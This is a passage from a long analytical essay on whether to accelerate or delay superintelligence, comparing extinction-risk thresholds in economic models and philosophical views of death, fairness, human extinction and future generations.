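### Why another model gives 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a limit on acceptable extinction risk far below any of Jones's. In their model, AI either takes over the economy's main decisions and raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, or is misaligned and everyone dies immediately. With γ at 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, they find the gamble worthwhile only if the extinction risk is below 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and later discussion both give 0.28%.) Under log utility, the limit in the same case is 45%.

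They also consider faster growth that is certain to end in extinction. At γ = 1.5, this growth is worth having only if humanity survives at least another 196 years. Under log utility, 42 years is enough.

Most of the gap between their 0.28% and Jones's limits comes from the price of life. Discounting explains little of it, since their figure at γ = 1.5 stays between 0.08% and 0.28% for discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. Steady population growth doesn't explain it either, because it works like a lower discount rate in their formula.

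Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner make no such adjustment. They set utility to zero when consumption is barely enough to survive on, and the results in their table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Using Jones's figure of $40,000 for a year's consumption, the life of a 40-year-old would be worth almost $700 million, about 70 times what US agencies assume.

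The next table keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only the price of life.

| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit if a year is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Raising γ in their model therefore makes wealth less useful, as it does in Jones's, but it also multiplies the price of life. When both models use the same price, the limits at γ = 2 are close to his.

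Growiec and Prettner describe γ = 1.5 as realistic. It may well be realistic as a measure of how people feel about money, but the price of life that comes with it is not realistic. Someone could defend a very high price by arguing that extinction is much worse than the separate deaths it involves. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary argument that people should fear a shared risk more than separate risks of the same size, but they don't derive their price from it.

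Their 0.28% limit also leaves out medical progress. Suppose one percentage point of their 3% discount rate stands for ordinary deaths and AI halves those deaths. Their formula would then give a limit of about 17%, even with a year of life worth 430 years of consumption. Valuing life highly rules out risking lives for money, but it hardly affects the case for risking lives to extend life, because it raises the value of the life lost and the life gained equally.

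### Paying to lower the risk

If people can reduce the risk before they take it, they should usually pay a great deal to do so. In his 2025 paper, Jones notes that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. In his main case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk within a decade, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for ten years. If the risk is only 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. He gives no weight to future generations in either calculation.

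Growiec and Prettner find that even under log utility, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in their model grows by 30% a year, which would make up the loss in about seven years.

People can also accept a delay in exchange for lower risk. Houlden considers a six-month pause that cuts a yearly extinction risk of 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only when utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, it raises the value of the future by about 3%. In the other cases, it does slight harm because it delays growth. Houlden later found an error in his table of the best pause lengths. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases where the table had no pause.

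The economist Li Gan reports a much better trade-off. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that diverts computing power to safety research and reaches each new level of capability at most a year late. In one scenario, this cuts the probability of permanently losing control of AI from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't convert the risk into money, but Jones values a remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, which allows a rough comparison. Even if people consumed only AI services, they would lose about 0.65 years of consumption, so cutting the risk of death by less than 0.4 percentage points would make up for the loss.

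By the simplest calculation, deaths during a year's delay add another 0.76 points, about twice as much as the lost services. Together the two come to little more than one point, compared with a 67-point fall in the risk of losing control. However, not every loss of control would kill everyone, and both the 75% and the scenario's assumptions about safety research are based on forecasters' judgment.

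## Is every death equally bad, whatever its cause?

The models so far give the same weight to a death from heart failure and a death caused by a misaligned AI, provided the two people lose the same number of years. Some people would give natural deaths less weight, because most of them come after long lives. Others would give deaths from misaligned AI more weight, because everyone would die at once.

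### What a death takes away

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot be bad for the person who dies, because that person no longer exists to suffer from it. If he was right, neither a painless extinction nor a painless death during a delay in AI would harm the people who died. Accepting his argument would therefore remove most of the case for speeding up AI, as well as the main objection to it.

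The most widely accepted reply is the deprivation account. Nagel's *Death* (1970) argues that death is bad because of the good life it takes away, not because being dead is unpleasant. To measure the loss, philosophers usually compare a person's whole life with the life she would have had if she had not died when she did (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Death*, 2002).

On this account, the cause of death matters only if it affects how painful dying is or what would have happened had the person lived. A man of 40 who would otherwise have lived to 80 loses as much to an engineered virus as to a heart attack.

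How bad a death is depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a woman of 85 has six years left and a woman of 20 has 60. The younger woman loses ten times as many years by dying today. But if superintelligence would have kept both of them young and healthy for 1,400 years, they lose the same amount.

It may seem odd to tell the family of an 85-year-old that she has lost 1,400 years. Nagel notes that people regard Keats's death at 24 as tragic and Tolstoy's at 82 as normal, and he asks how possible a longer life must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. He leans towards counting even a death in old age as one. If people normally lived for a thousand years, he writes, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and as things are, "it may just be a more widespread tragedy."

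The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that points the other way. A man decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. You would have been rich, yet it is unclear that his death harmed you. A patient who dies a year before a cure arrives may be in the same position. But this matters less for a decision about timing than it seems to, because if the man were alive and choosing whether to give you the ticket, he would have to consider how much you would gain, whether or not missing out would be a misfortune.

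### Ties to a later self

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks it can be reasonable for a person of 20 not to care much about what happens to her in the year 3000. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, he argues that the strength of a person's interest in a future good depends on how large the good is and how closely she is connected to the later self who would enjoy it. These connections include memories, beliefs, desires and character, and they normally weaken over time.

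McMahan developed the account to explain why the death of a fetus seems less bad than the death of a teenager, although the fetus loses more years. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, he criticises the Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project that measures the harm diseases do, for counting only the years lost after birth. That method would favour saving very premature babies over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds. The bioethicist Joseph Millum points out that QALYs rest on the same assumption, so the models that use them already assume one side of this dispute is right.

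McMahan doesn't say how fast the connections weaken. As an illustration, if they weaken by half every 20 years and we weight each future year by the strength of the connection to it, a life of *T* more years is worth 28.9 × (1 − 2^(−*T*/20)) weighted years.

| | Woman of 85 | Woman of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without superintelligence | 6 | 60 |
| The same years, weighted | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| Years left after a successful launch | 1,400 | 1,400 |
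| The same years, weighted | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Highest risk worth taking, counting years | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| Highest risk worth taking, counting weighted years | 81% | 12.5% |

The last two rows assume that superintelligence must be launched now or never. With weighting, the younger woman gains little from the distant centuries, because she already has most of the future she is closely connected to. The older woman gains a great deal, so a 50% risk would be worth taking for her but not for the younger woman. The arithmetic is the same as for a discount rate of about 3.5% a year, but a person may discount later years out of impatience, whereas on McMahan's account she has less at stake in them.

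The illustration may exaggerate how much the connections fade, because McMahan also gives weight to overlapping chains of memory and character, which could link a person to a much later self even after she had forgotten her early life. Glannon (2002), however, argues in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* that a much longer life would be undesirable partly because it would severely weaken the grounds for caring about one's future self. Mosakas (2025), in *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, replies that weaker connections might make death less bad, but that the later years would still benefit the person who lived them.

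Bostrom expects superintelligence to regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease. If this did not bring back a patient's memories and character, the deprivation account could still count her as gaining centuries of life. On McMahan's account, she would have only a weak interest in that life, because it would be much like someone else's.

In *The Badness of Dying Early*, the economist and philosopher John Broome raises problems for two versions of McMahan's account. He objects that interests which vary over time can lead to contradictory advice. In one of his cases, a woman of 30 has reason to ensure she accepts a painful treatment at 90, although at 90 she will have reason to refuse it. McMahan answers that it can be rational to act against an interest one will have later. The example of the two women above avoids this problem because, when connections weaken at a constant rate, the 20-year-old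 can refuse a 50% risk now and still agree that she should accept it at 85.

### Years lost on each side of the sum

The simplest sum counted deaths and gave a break-even figure of 0.76 percentage points for a year's delay. Counting years can change that figure a great deal. Suppose the 62 million people who die during the year would each have had ten more years, and extinction would take 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people. Then

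(62 million × 10) ÷ (8.2 billion × 40) ≈ 0.19%

The delay now has to lower extinction risk by only about a quarter as much. This assumes that superintelligence would give people only ordinary lifespans. If it gave everyone 1,400 years, the 1,400 would appear on both sides and cancel out, and the figure would return to 0.76.

| Years lost by each person who dies during the delay | Years lost by each person in an extinction | Break-even reduction in risk |
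|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.19 points |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.76 points |
| 10 | 400 | 0.02 points |
| 1,400 | 40 | 26 points |

The third row describes medicine that stops ageing but cannot reverse it. An 85-year-old would keep an 85-year-old's body and probably die within about ten years, while younger people might live for centuries. Such medicine would greatly benefit most people alive, but delaying it by a year would do little harm, because the people most likely to die during that year have the least to gain from it.

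The last row mistakenly compares the centuries a dying patient might have had with the decades everyone else has now. If a year's delay prevents an extinction, the survivors get the new medicine too, so an early launch that goes wrong also takes 1,400 years from each of them. The figure of 40 years would be right only if nobody could launch superintelligence later.

### Has an old person had her share?

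A person may accept that an 85-year-old would lose as much by dying as anyone else and still think the young should be saved first. The philosopher John Harris considered this problem for hospitals that cannot treat everyone.

In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) first argues for ignoring age. Anyone who wants to go on living has the rest of their life to lose, and may value it just as much at 70 as at 17, so cutting that life short is equally unjust at either age. This is a strong reason to count deaths equally, as in the simplest sum.

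A count of deaths doesn't measure what life extension is worth, though. People who lived for 1,400 years would still die, so superintelligence would postpone their deaths without reducing the total. In *The Contested Value of Life*, Holm describes a related problem with counting lives saved. Before mechanical ventilators, people pumped air into polio patients' lungs by hand, and each new shift arguably saved the patient's life again. Counting the years added would avoid this problem, but length has no weight in Harris's argument. Harris himself found some cases embarrassing, such as a choice between one more month for 120,000 cancer patients and ten more years for 1,000.

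He then considers a compromise, the fair innings argument, under which everyone is entitled to a reasonable span, say 70 years. Any years after that are a bonus, and helping others reach 70 may take priority over them. In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) turns the idea into something planners can measure. He looks at health over a whole lifetime, so someone who has been ill for decades has had less than their age suggests. His analysis implies favouring the young even more than getting the most health from a budget would.

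A fair innings of 70 years favours delaying AI, because many of the people who would die during a delay have already passed 70, while extinction would prevent billions from reaching it. Harris worried that the threshold could slide, since a patient of 30 can always argue that she should get the ten extra years that a patient of 40 has already had. He also accepted that the threshold might change as medicine improved. If superintelligence made it normal to live to 500, a woman who died at 85 would have had far less than her fair share. According to Holm, Harris later gave up the fair innings argument and returned to ignoring age.

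Bostrom distinguishes the fair innings view from the "full cup" view, which holds that years beyond about 70 are worth little even to the person who lives them. The full cup view would sharply lower the risk worth taking. Suppose a woman of 20 can expect to live 46 of the 50 years before she turns 70, allowing for the chance of an early death. A successful launch would raise that to about 49, so in a now-or-never choice she should accept a risk of at most about 6%, unless the launch also made her life better. If all her years counted fully, she could accept a risk of more than 95%.

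Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He thinks it confuses being old with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with age but that medicine might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Relatives and other representatives underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. Bostrom argues convincingly that years late in life are valuable, but he doesn't answer Williams, who could agree that a 90-year-old would enjoy another decade and still give it to someone who has had only 30 years.

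### Priority for the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours launching AI earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may die before a launch becomes safer.

Giving priority to the poor also favours speed, as long as the new treatments reach them. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries, though younger, have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because the gap in life expectancy is larger than the gap in age.

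Whether the old are worse off than the young depends on how one compares their lives. Bostrom considers four ways:

| What makes a person better off | Whose interests get extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | Old people | Earlier |
| More years already lived | Young people | Pulls later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people, with the shortest expected totals at around 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
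| Reaching about 70, with little gain afterwards | Young people | Considerably later |

Bostrom tests the first three with an example. A child of 10 and a woman of 20 have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Counting years already lived favours the child, counting years left favours the woman, and counting total years treats them equally. Bostrom finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim, so he rejects counting years already lived.

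In all four cases, he ranks people by the lives they would have without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead rank them by how their lives actually turn out, which would put people who die young in a catastrophe among the worst off. Suppose that doubling a short life counts for as much as doubling a long one. A person of 75 who dies during a delay gets 75 years instead of 1,475, and a person of 30 who dies in an extinction gets 30 instead of 1,430. If these cases are typical, the first loss is about 77% as bad as the second. Priority for the worse off then favours waiting, because it lowers the break-even figure from 0.76 points to about 0.58.

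There is an argument for each version. A policymaker today can identify the old and sick, who need help soon, but can't identify in advance a group of young people who will die in a catastrophe, because either all young people will or none will. But if the catastrophe happened, each of them would have had a very short life, and their earlier good prospects would be no consolation.

### Getting used to death

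Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) is a story about how people come to accept deaths they cannot prevent. A dragon demands ten thousand people every evening. After failing to kill it, people organise trains to deliver the victims on time, and wise men say that a limited life is a blessing. When a missile that could kill the dragon becomes possible, the kingdom takes years to decide to build it and years more to finish it. The missile kills the dragon, and the king grieves for the people who would be alive if he had started sooner.

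The dragon represents ageing, and some real arguments resemble those of the wise men. The bioethicist Leon Kass argues that people take life seriously because they know it will end, and doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games. Mosakas replies that extra years are worth having if they contain more good than bad, even if they are less exciting than earlier ones. People who stopped ageing would also remain mortal, since accidents and disease could still kill them.

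The fable is persuasive about how much is lost in natural deaths. If a new machine killed 170,000 people a day, hardly anyone would call the deaths natural or say that the victims had lived long enough. But the people in the story do not have to accept a large chance that the missile will kill them all. The fable gives a reason to count the full loss when an 85-year-old dies, and the same reason applies to everyone who would die in an extinction. Applying this reasoning to the sums above raises the break-even figure only from 0.19 points to 0.76.

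Mosakas also argues that people who don't know whether they would enjoy a much longer life should try it and find out, because death is irreversible. This is good advice if the treatment is safe, but if the treatment might kill everyone, trying it also risks an irreversible loss.

### Dying together

One of Bostrom's readers challenged his model with a case in which it is certain that 97% of people will die. That case and a 97% chance that everyone dies both mean about eight billion expected deaths and an average of 42 more years of life per person, yet many people judge them differently. In the simplest sum, the comparison is similar but less extreme, between 62 million certain deaths and a 0.76% chance of 8.2 billion.

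Dying in an extinction could be worse for the people who die than dying an ordinary death. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is good for a person when her desires come true, even if she never finds out. A woman who dies at 85 may have wanted her children to live well and her work to last, and both may still happen after she dies, but not if everyone else dies too. But 62 million ordinary deaths also leave many more millions of people grieving for years, which wouldn't happen in an extinction because nobody would survive to grieve.

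Fairness also matters, but it can favour sharing the risk, as the decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose a dangerous job will kill one of two workers on average. Under one plan, a particular worker is certain to die. Under the other, each worker has an independent 50% chance of dying, so there is a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one does and a 25% chance that both do. The second plan seems fairer. But someone who prefers it, and judges plans only by how many people die, must also prefer a coin flip between no deaths and two deaths over the certainty of one death.

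Such a person cannot also hold that one large disaster is worse than the same expected number of deaths in small accidents. Natural deaths occur mainly among the old, while AI could put everyone at the same risk, so a preference for equal risks gives some reason to prefer the risk from AI. A person can prefer equal risks and still think large disasters are worse if they care about more than the number of deaths. The workers could draw lots, which would give them equal chances without risking both their lives.

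The economist Marc Fleurbaey focuses on fairness in outcomes instead of chances. In *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), he proposes replacing each possible outcome with an equally good one in which everyone fares the same, and then averaging over the possibilities. With a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years, the average is 42 years, because people already fare the same in each outcome. If 97% of people die and the other 3% live for another 1,400 years, the outcome is extremely unequal. Under a moderate aversion to inequality (averaging the square roots of people's remaining years and squaring the result), it is only as good as everyone living for another 1.3 years.

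This gives formal support to Bostrom's reply that some people object to unequal outcomes. A person could accept the gamble with everyone's life, because 42 years is slightly more than the 40 people have now, and still reject the certain killing by a wide margin. A plain sum misses this difference because it gives both cases the same value.

But many people think the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave no one alive. Fleurbaey's method cannot explain that judgement if it counts only people now alive. On the same scale, if everyone could live for 1,400 years, the deaths of the first 3% of people would lower the score by about 83 years, while the deaths of the last 3% would lower it by 1.3 years.

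## Is extinction worse than everyone dying in turn?

Without much better medicine, almost everyone alive today will be dead within about a century, whether or not humanity survives. Extinction would make them die sooner. A calculation that counts only people alive today includes the years they would lose, but it leaves out any loss from having no one come after them.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

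One of Parfit's reasons was all the happiness that people might enjoy while the Earth remains habitable. Another was what they might still achieve in science, art and morality. Coghlan (2014), in *What’s The Worst That Could Happen?*, emphasises morality. Parfit believed that moral philosophy had made little progress under religion and might make a great deal without it, so extinction could mean that nobody ever worked out what is right and wrong. Coghlan finds this too narrow and adds the whole range of human achievement, including literature, law and medicine.

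At today's population, the second war would kill 82 million more people than the first, about as many as die naturally in 16 months. If only the number of deaths matters, killing the last survivors of the first war would be about as bad as delaying a perfectly safe superintelligence by 16 months. Some people will find this absurd because killing is wrong. But anyone who would find it just as absurd if a natural disease killed the survivors must think that extinction is bad for some reason besides the deaths.

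### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, such as the deaths, pain and fear it involves. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because of what is lost when humanity ends. Torres holds an equivalence view and still thinks that an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be unimaginably terrible. The two sides disagree about how much worse such a catastrophe would be than eight billion separate deaths.

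The simplest calculation assumes an equivalence view, and a year's delay then breaks even if it lowers extinction risk by 0.76 percentage points. If the further loss is instead *k* times as bad as the deaths, the break-even reduction is 0.76 ÷ (1 + *k*) points. That is 0.38 points if the further loss is as bad as the deaths, and 0.07 if it is ten times as bad.

Natural deaths do not bring the further loss, because other people carry on. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, points out that humanity survives because people die at different times. In its model, the prospect of dying makes people impatient, but having children can at least partly offset this. The prospect of extinction makes them impatient in every case the paper considers.

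### The case for equivalence

In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), the philosopher James Lenman asks why it should matter when humanity dies out, since it will eventually. Whenever extinction comes, there will be a last generation that may suffer from knowing it is the last. More people will have lived if extinction comes later, but many philosophers doubt that having more people is better in itself. Human history also has no natural shape, as a play does, that an early ending would spoil. Lenman concludes that someone looking at history from outside time would have little reason to prefer a late extinction to an early one. People living within history do have reasons, because they care about particular people and projects they want to outlast them.

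A woman of 30 has a reason to postpone her death, even though she will die at some point anyway, because more years would be good for her. Lenman can accept this and keep his argument about extinction by replying that humanity is not a person for whom anything can be good.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She is a contractualist, so she thinks, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a rule only because of what it would do to someone. Those who are never born have no complaint, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself an individual's complaint. People now alive can object to dying early or in pain, and to the distress of knowing that nobody will follow them. So letting an AI kill everyone, even painlessly, would be wrong for the same reasons as letting it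 kill the same people in any other way.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), the blogger Nicholas Decker draws the much bolder conclusion that people should accept even a substantial risk of extinction if the only alternative is to stop developing AI completely. Everyone is going to die anyway, he argues, so extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". Like Epicurus, he adds that the dead don't mind being dead. He also doesn't think the people who would have been born without AGI have a special claim, since even a slight delay in their conception would have produced different people.

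But murder also only makes a death come sooner, and it is bad because it takes years from the victim. Extinction would take years from everyone. Epicurus's argument weakens Decker's case for AGI as much as the case against it. That leaves Bostrom's comparison between building superintelligence now and never building it, in which people risk losing decades of life for a chance to live for centuries. That comparison doesn't depend on the claim that extinction is nothing special, and it gives no reason to hurry if waiting would make the launch safer.

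### What people would lose besides their lives

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also considers the scenario in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone is infertile and no child has been born for a generation. The reader wouldn't die early in either case, and in the second case nobody would. Scheffler still expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. Medical researchers would have little reason to start work that would take decades, and even art and scholarship might seem less worthwhile.

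People know that everyone now alive will die, yet they carry on with their lives. Scheffler infers that, in some ways, the birth of strangers after they die matters more to people than their own survival and that of everyone they love. If he is right, extinction is worse than everyone dying in turn, even by the standards of the people who would die.

Four philosophers replied to him in the same book. Harry Frankfurt thought that music, friendship and many other things would still be worth having without any future generations. Susan Wolf pointed out that people don't despair that humanity will die out in the very distant future, and asked whether they would be right to despair if it were going to die out soon.

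Despair would matter little if an AI killed everyone suddenly, since nobody would have time to feel it. But Scheffler's cases show that people's activities often depend on a future they will never see. A woman who has spent 20 years looking for a cure for a rare disease wants it to help patients after she dies. If everyone died tomorrow, her work would have been for nothing, even if she never knew it.

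Scheffler starts from what people care about, whereas Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, partly because people can reason, act morally and create art. On Frick's account, this value gives people a reason to keep humanity in existence, but not to make it as large as possible. Similarly, many people want a language to survive without thinking it would be twice as valuable with twice as many speakers. A person can therefore regard extinction as a loss beyond the individual deaths and still see no reason to have children merely because the children would be happy.

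Lenman's question applies to Frick as well. A language that people speak for 2,000 years is not obviously better than one they speak for 1,000, and humanity has already existed for a long time. Scheffler answers that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. This explains why people who value humanity want it to survive, but it doesn't show that they would be mistaken to stop wanting that. Coghlan mentions the philosopher R. M. Hare, who regarded ideals of this kind as preferences that matter only because people have them. Even if Hare was right, extinction would frustrate a great many preferences.

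### A world without births

If a virus made everyone infertile tomorrow but did not otherwise affect their health, the 8.2 billion people alive today would die when they would have died anyway. Humanity would be extinct in about 120 years.

Finneron-Burns, who holds an equivalence view, could still say that releasing the virus would be wrong, because many people who wanted children could not have them and the last old people would have nobody to grow their food or nurse them. To find out whether extinction itself is bad, we have to remove those harms as well. Suppose instead that everyone freely decides not to have children, and that machines will look after the last people. On her view, nothing wrong has then happened.

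Scheffler's and Frick's arguments also have different implications in this version. If people have stopped caring whether anyone comes after them, extinction no longer frustrates their wishes or makes their work pointless, so Scheffler's argument, which rests on what people care about, is much weaker. Frick's argument doesn't depend on their wishes, so he can still say that something of great value has ended.

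Most people would probably be horrified by the virus, but they may be reacting to the childless couples and neglected old people rather than to extinction itself. The voluntary version avoids this confusion, but it is so unlike real life that few people can be confident of their reaction to it.

### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public. In a first study of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. The researchers then asked other participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more plausible that the survivors could recover. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between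 the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

In one group's version, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another's it made people sterile without killing them. A third group was reminded that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. A fourth was told that the future would be very long and free of war, crime and sadness unless everyone died. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

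| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People most concerned with existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | | |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Kills people, with a very good future for any survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

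Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless prompted to consider them. The sterility version supports this less clearly than the others, because it made a large difference in Britain but a smaller one in the United States that was not statistically significant. The version with the very good future may also have led people towards an answer by telling them that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. That version is still relevant to AI, because the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence bringing a similar future.

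Someone can believe in a further loss and still choose the first difference when asked the plain question. If we count only deaths, the first difference is 80% of humanity and the second is 20%. Someone who also believes in a further loss would choose the second only if that loss were worse than the deaths of another 60% of humanity, or about 4.9 billion people, which means a *k* above 0.6 in the formula above. The low percentages therefore suggest that most people put *k* below 0.6 when nobody prompts them, which would leave the break-even figure between 0.47 and 0.76 points. They don't show that most people hold an equivalence view. When the future is very good, most put *k* above 0.6.

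The American and Oxford studies repeated the British one, but no other team appears to have published a direct replication. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked related questions in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said that extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. Americans rated three reasons most highly: the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. The first two concern losses beyond the deaths themselves. On average, participants thought that even a painless extinction would be bad. However, most had imagined an event that killed everyone, which could cut lives short even if it were painless.

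Their priorities are harder to interpret. One American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight goals, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. When the researchers asked another sample about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Yet the median participant in that sample said extinction would have to be 30% likely this century to be the highest priority, and put the actual likelihood at 5%. In a later experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some people how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of a million would die before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5% but didn't change how people ranked it against other problems. Because these answers are so inconsistent, a figure such as 0.6 for *k* can only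 be a rough guide.

### Do living people care enough?

Even someone who thinks that only existing people matter has a reason to value humanity's survival, because many existing people want it. If a person's life goes better when her wishes come true, even after her death, then extinction would harm her both by killing her and by ending what she cared about. One participant in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper compared this to a vote in which each living person who strongly wants humanity to survive adds one vote for survival, and future people don't need to vote.

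This doesn't follow on every person-affecting view. If only experiences matter, a sudden extinction disappoints nobody. Parfit also doubted that the fulfilment of every wish benefits the person who has it. In one of his examples, he meets a sick stranger, hopes the stranger will recover and then forgets about it. The stranger's recovery would hardly make Parfit's own life better. Some people's wish for humanity to survive may be like that. But for a parent, or for the woman looking for a cure, the wish is closely connected to what she has done with her life. It would be strange to count her comfort as part of her good but not the fulfilment of this wish.

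Decker also says it is more responsible to care about the preferences of people alive now. He infers from this that extinction is one risk among many, but that follows only if those people don't much mind whether anyone comes after them.

Oliver Habryka argued about this in the comments on Bostrom's paper with Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. Habryka thinks people's concern for humanity's future is muddled but very strong. Governments plan climate policy decades ahead and nuclear waste storage for centuries. He is also confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily.

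Barnett accepts that people care somewhat about humanity's future, but he thinks this concern would have to be very strong to override their interest in whether they get Alzheimer's disease or their parents die, and he doubts that it is. He argues that research on saving and time discounting doesn't support a concern that strong, and that people are having fewer children than ever. Political debate is almost entirely about people now alive, and emissions have kept rising through decades of concern about the climate. He also cites Schubert and colleagues' result for the plain question.

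Bostrom sided partly with Barnett. He pointed out that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on benefits for the present population, and may even leave future generations worse off overall by running up debt. Habryka agreed that governments don't care about future people as much as present ones, and guessed that he doesn't either. But he thought this was very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life.

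Much of the behavior Barnett cites is compatible with caring whether humanity survives. A woman who saves nothing for people in the year 2500 may reasonably believe that her savings wouldn't help humanity last until then. A couple who don't want children may still want there to be people in the future, since others can have children. The survey result is more relevant, but it rules out only that unprompted people see extinction as a further loss more than 0.6 times as bad as everyone's deaths. Habryka's examples show that people care about the future, but not how much of their own lives they would give up for it.

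Bostrom's model can show how much they would need to care. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and people don't discount the future, those who care only about their own years of life should wait eight months before launching. Suppose each person also values humanity's survival as much as some number of years of her own life, whether or not she lives to see the launch. Waiting then has a further benefit, because it makes humanity more likely to survive.

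| Value of humanity's survival to each person | Best wait | Highest risk worth taking, now or never |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 97% |
| 140 years of her own life | 17 months | 88% |
| 840 years | 4.8 years | 61% |
| 1,400 years | 7.1 years | 49% |

A successful launch gives each survivor 1,400 years in this model, so the third row corresponds to a *k* of 0.6 and the last row to a *k* of 1. Barnett is right that a mild wish changes little, but a stronger one can lengthen the wait a great deal without overriding people's interest in their own lives. In the last row, people wait about ten times as long as they would if they considered only their own lives. The longer wait lowers their life expectancy by about 5%, from 1,120 years to 1,068, and roughly halves the risk at launch.

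Neither survey asked participants how many years of their own lives they would give up to make humanity's survival more likely. Their answers would do more to settle the argument between Barnett and Habryka than evidence about savings or nuclear waste.

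## Do future generations decide the question?

Adding 82 billion future people to the simplest calculation cut the reduction in extinction risk needed for a year's delay to break even from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.07. Many philosophers think there could be far more future people than that. Longtermism is the view that it is extremely important to shape the far future for the better. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) observes that its recent defenders all appeal to the future's enormous scale, mostly the number of people who might live in it. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) worked out what that scale implies for the choice between speed and safety.

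### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. With lifespans of about a century, or 3.2 billion seconds, every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents about 3 × 10¹³ possible lives. He also considers people who exist as computer simulations, which would raise the population to 10³⁸.

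He also assumes that these lives would be worth living, and that a life matters just as much if it comes late or if many other people are also happy. Together, these premises seem to make a strong case for haste, because even on the smaller estimate, a delay of two millionths of a second loses as many possible lives as there are natural deaths in a year.

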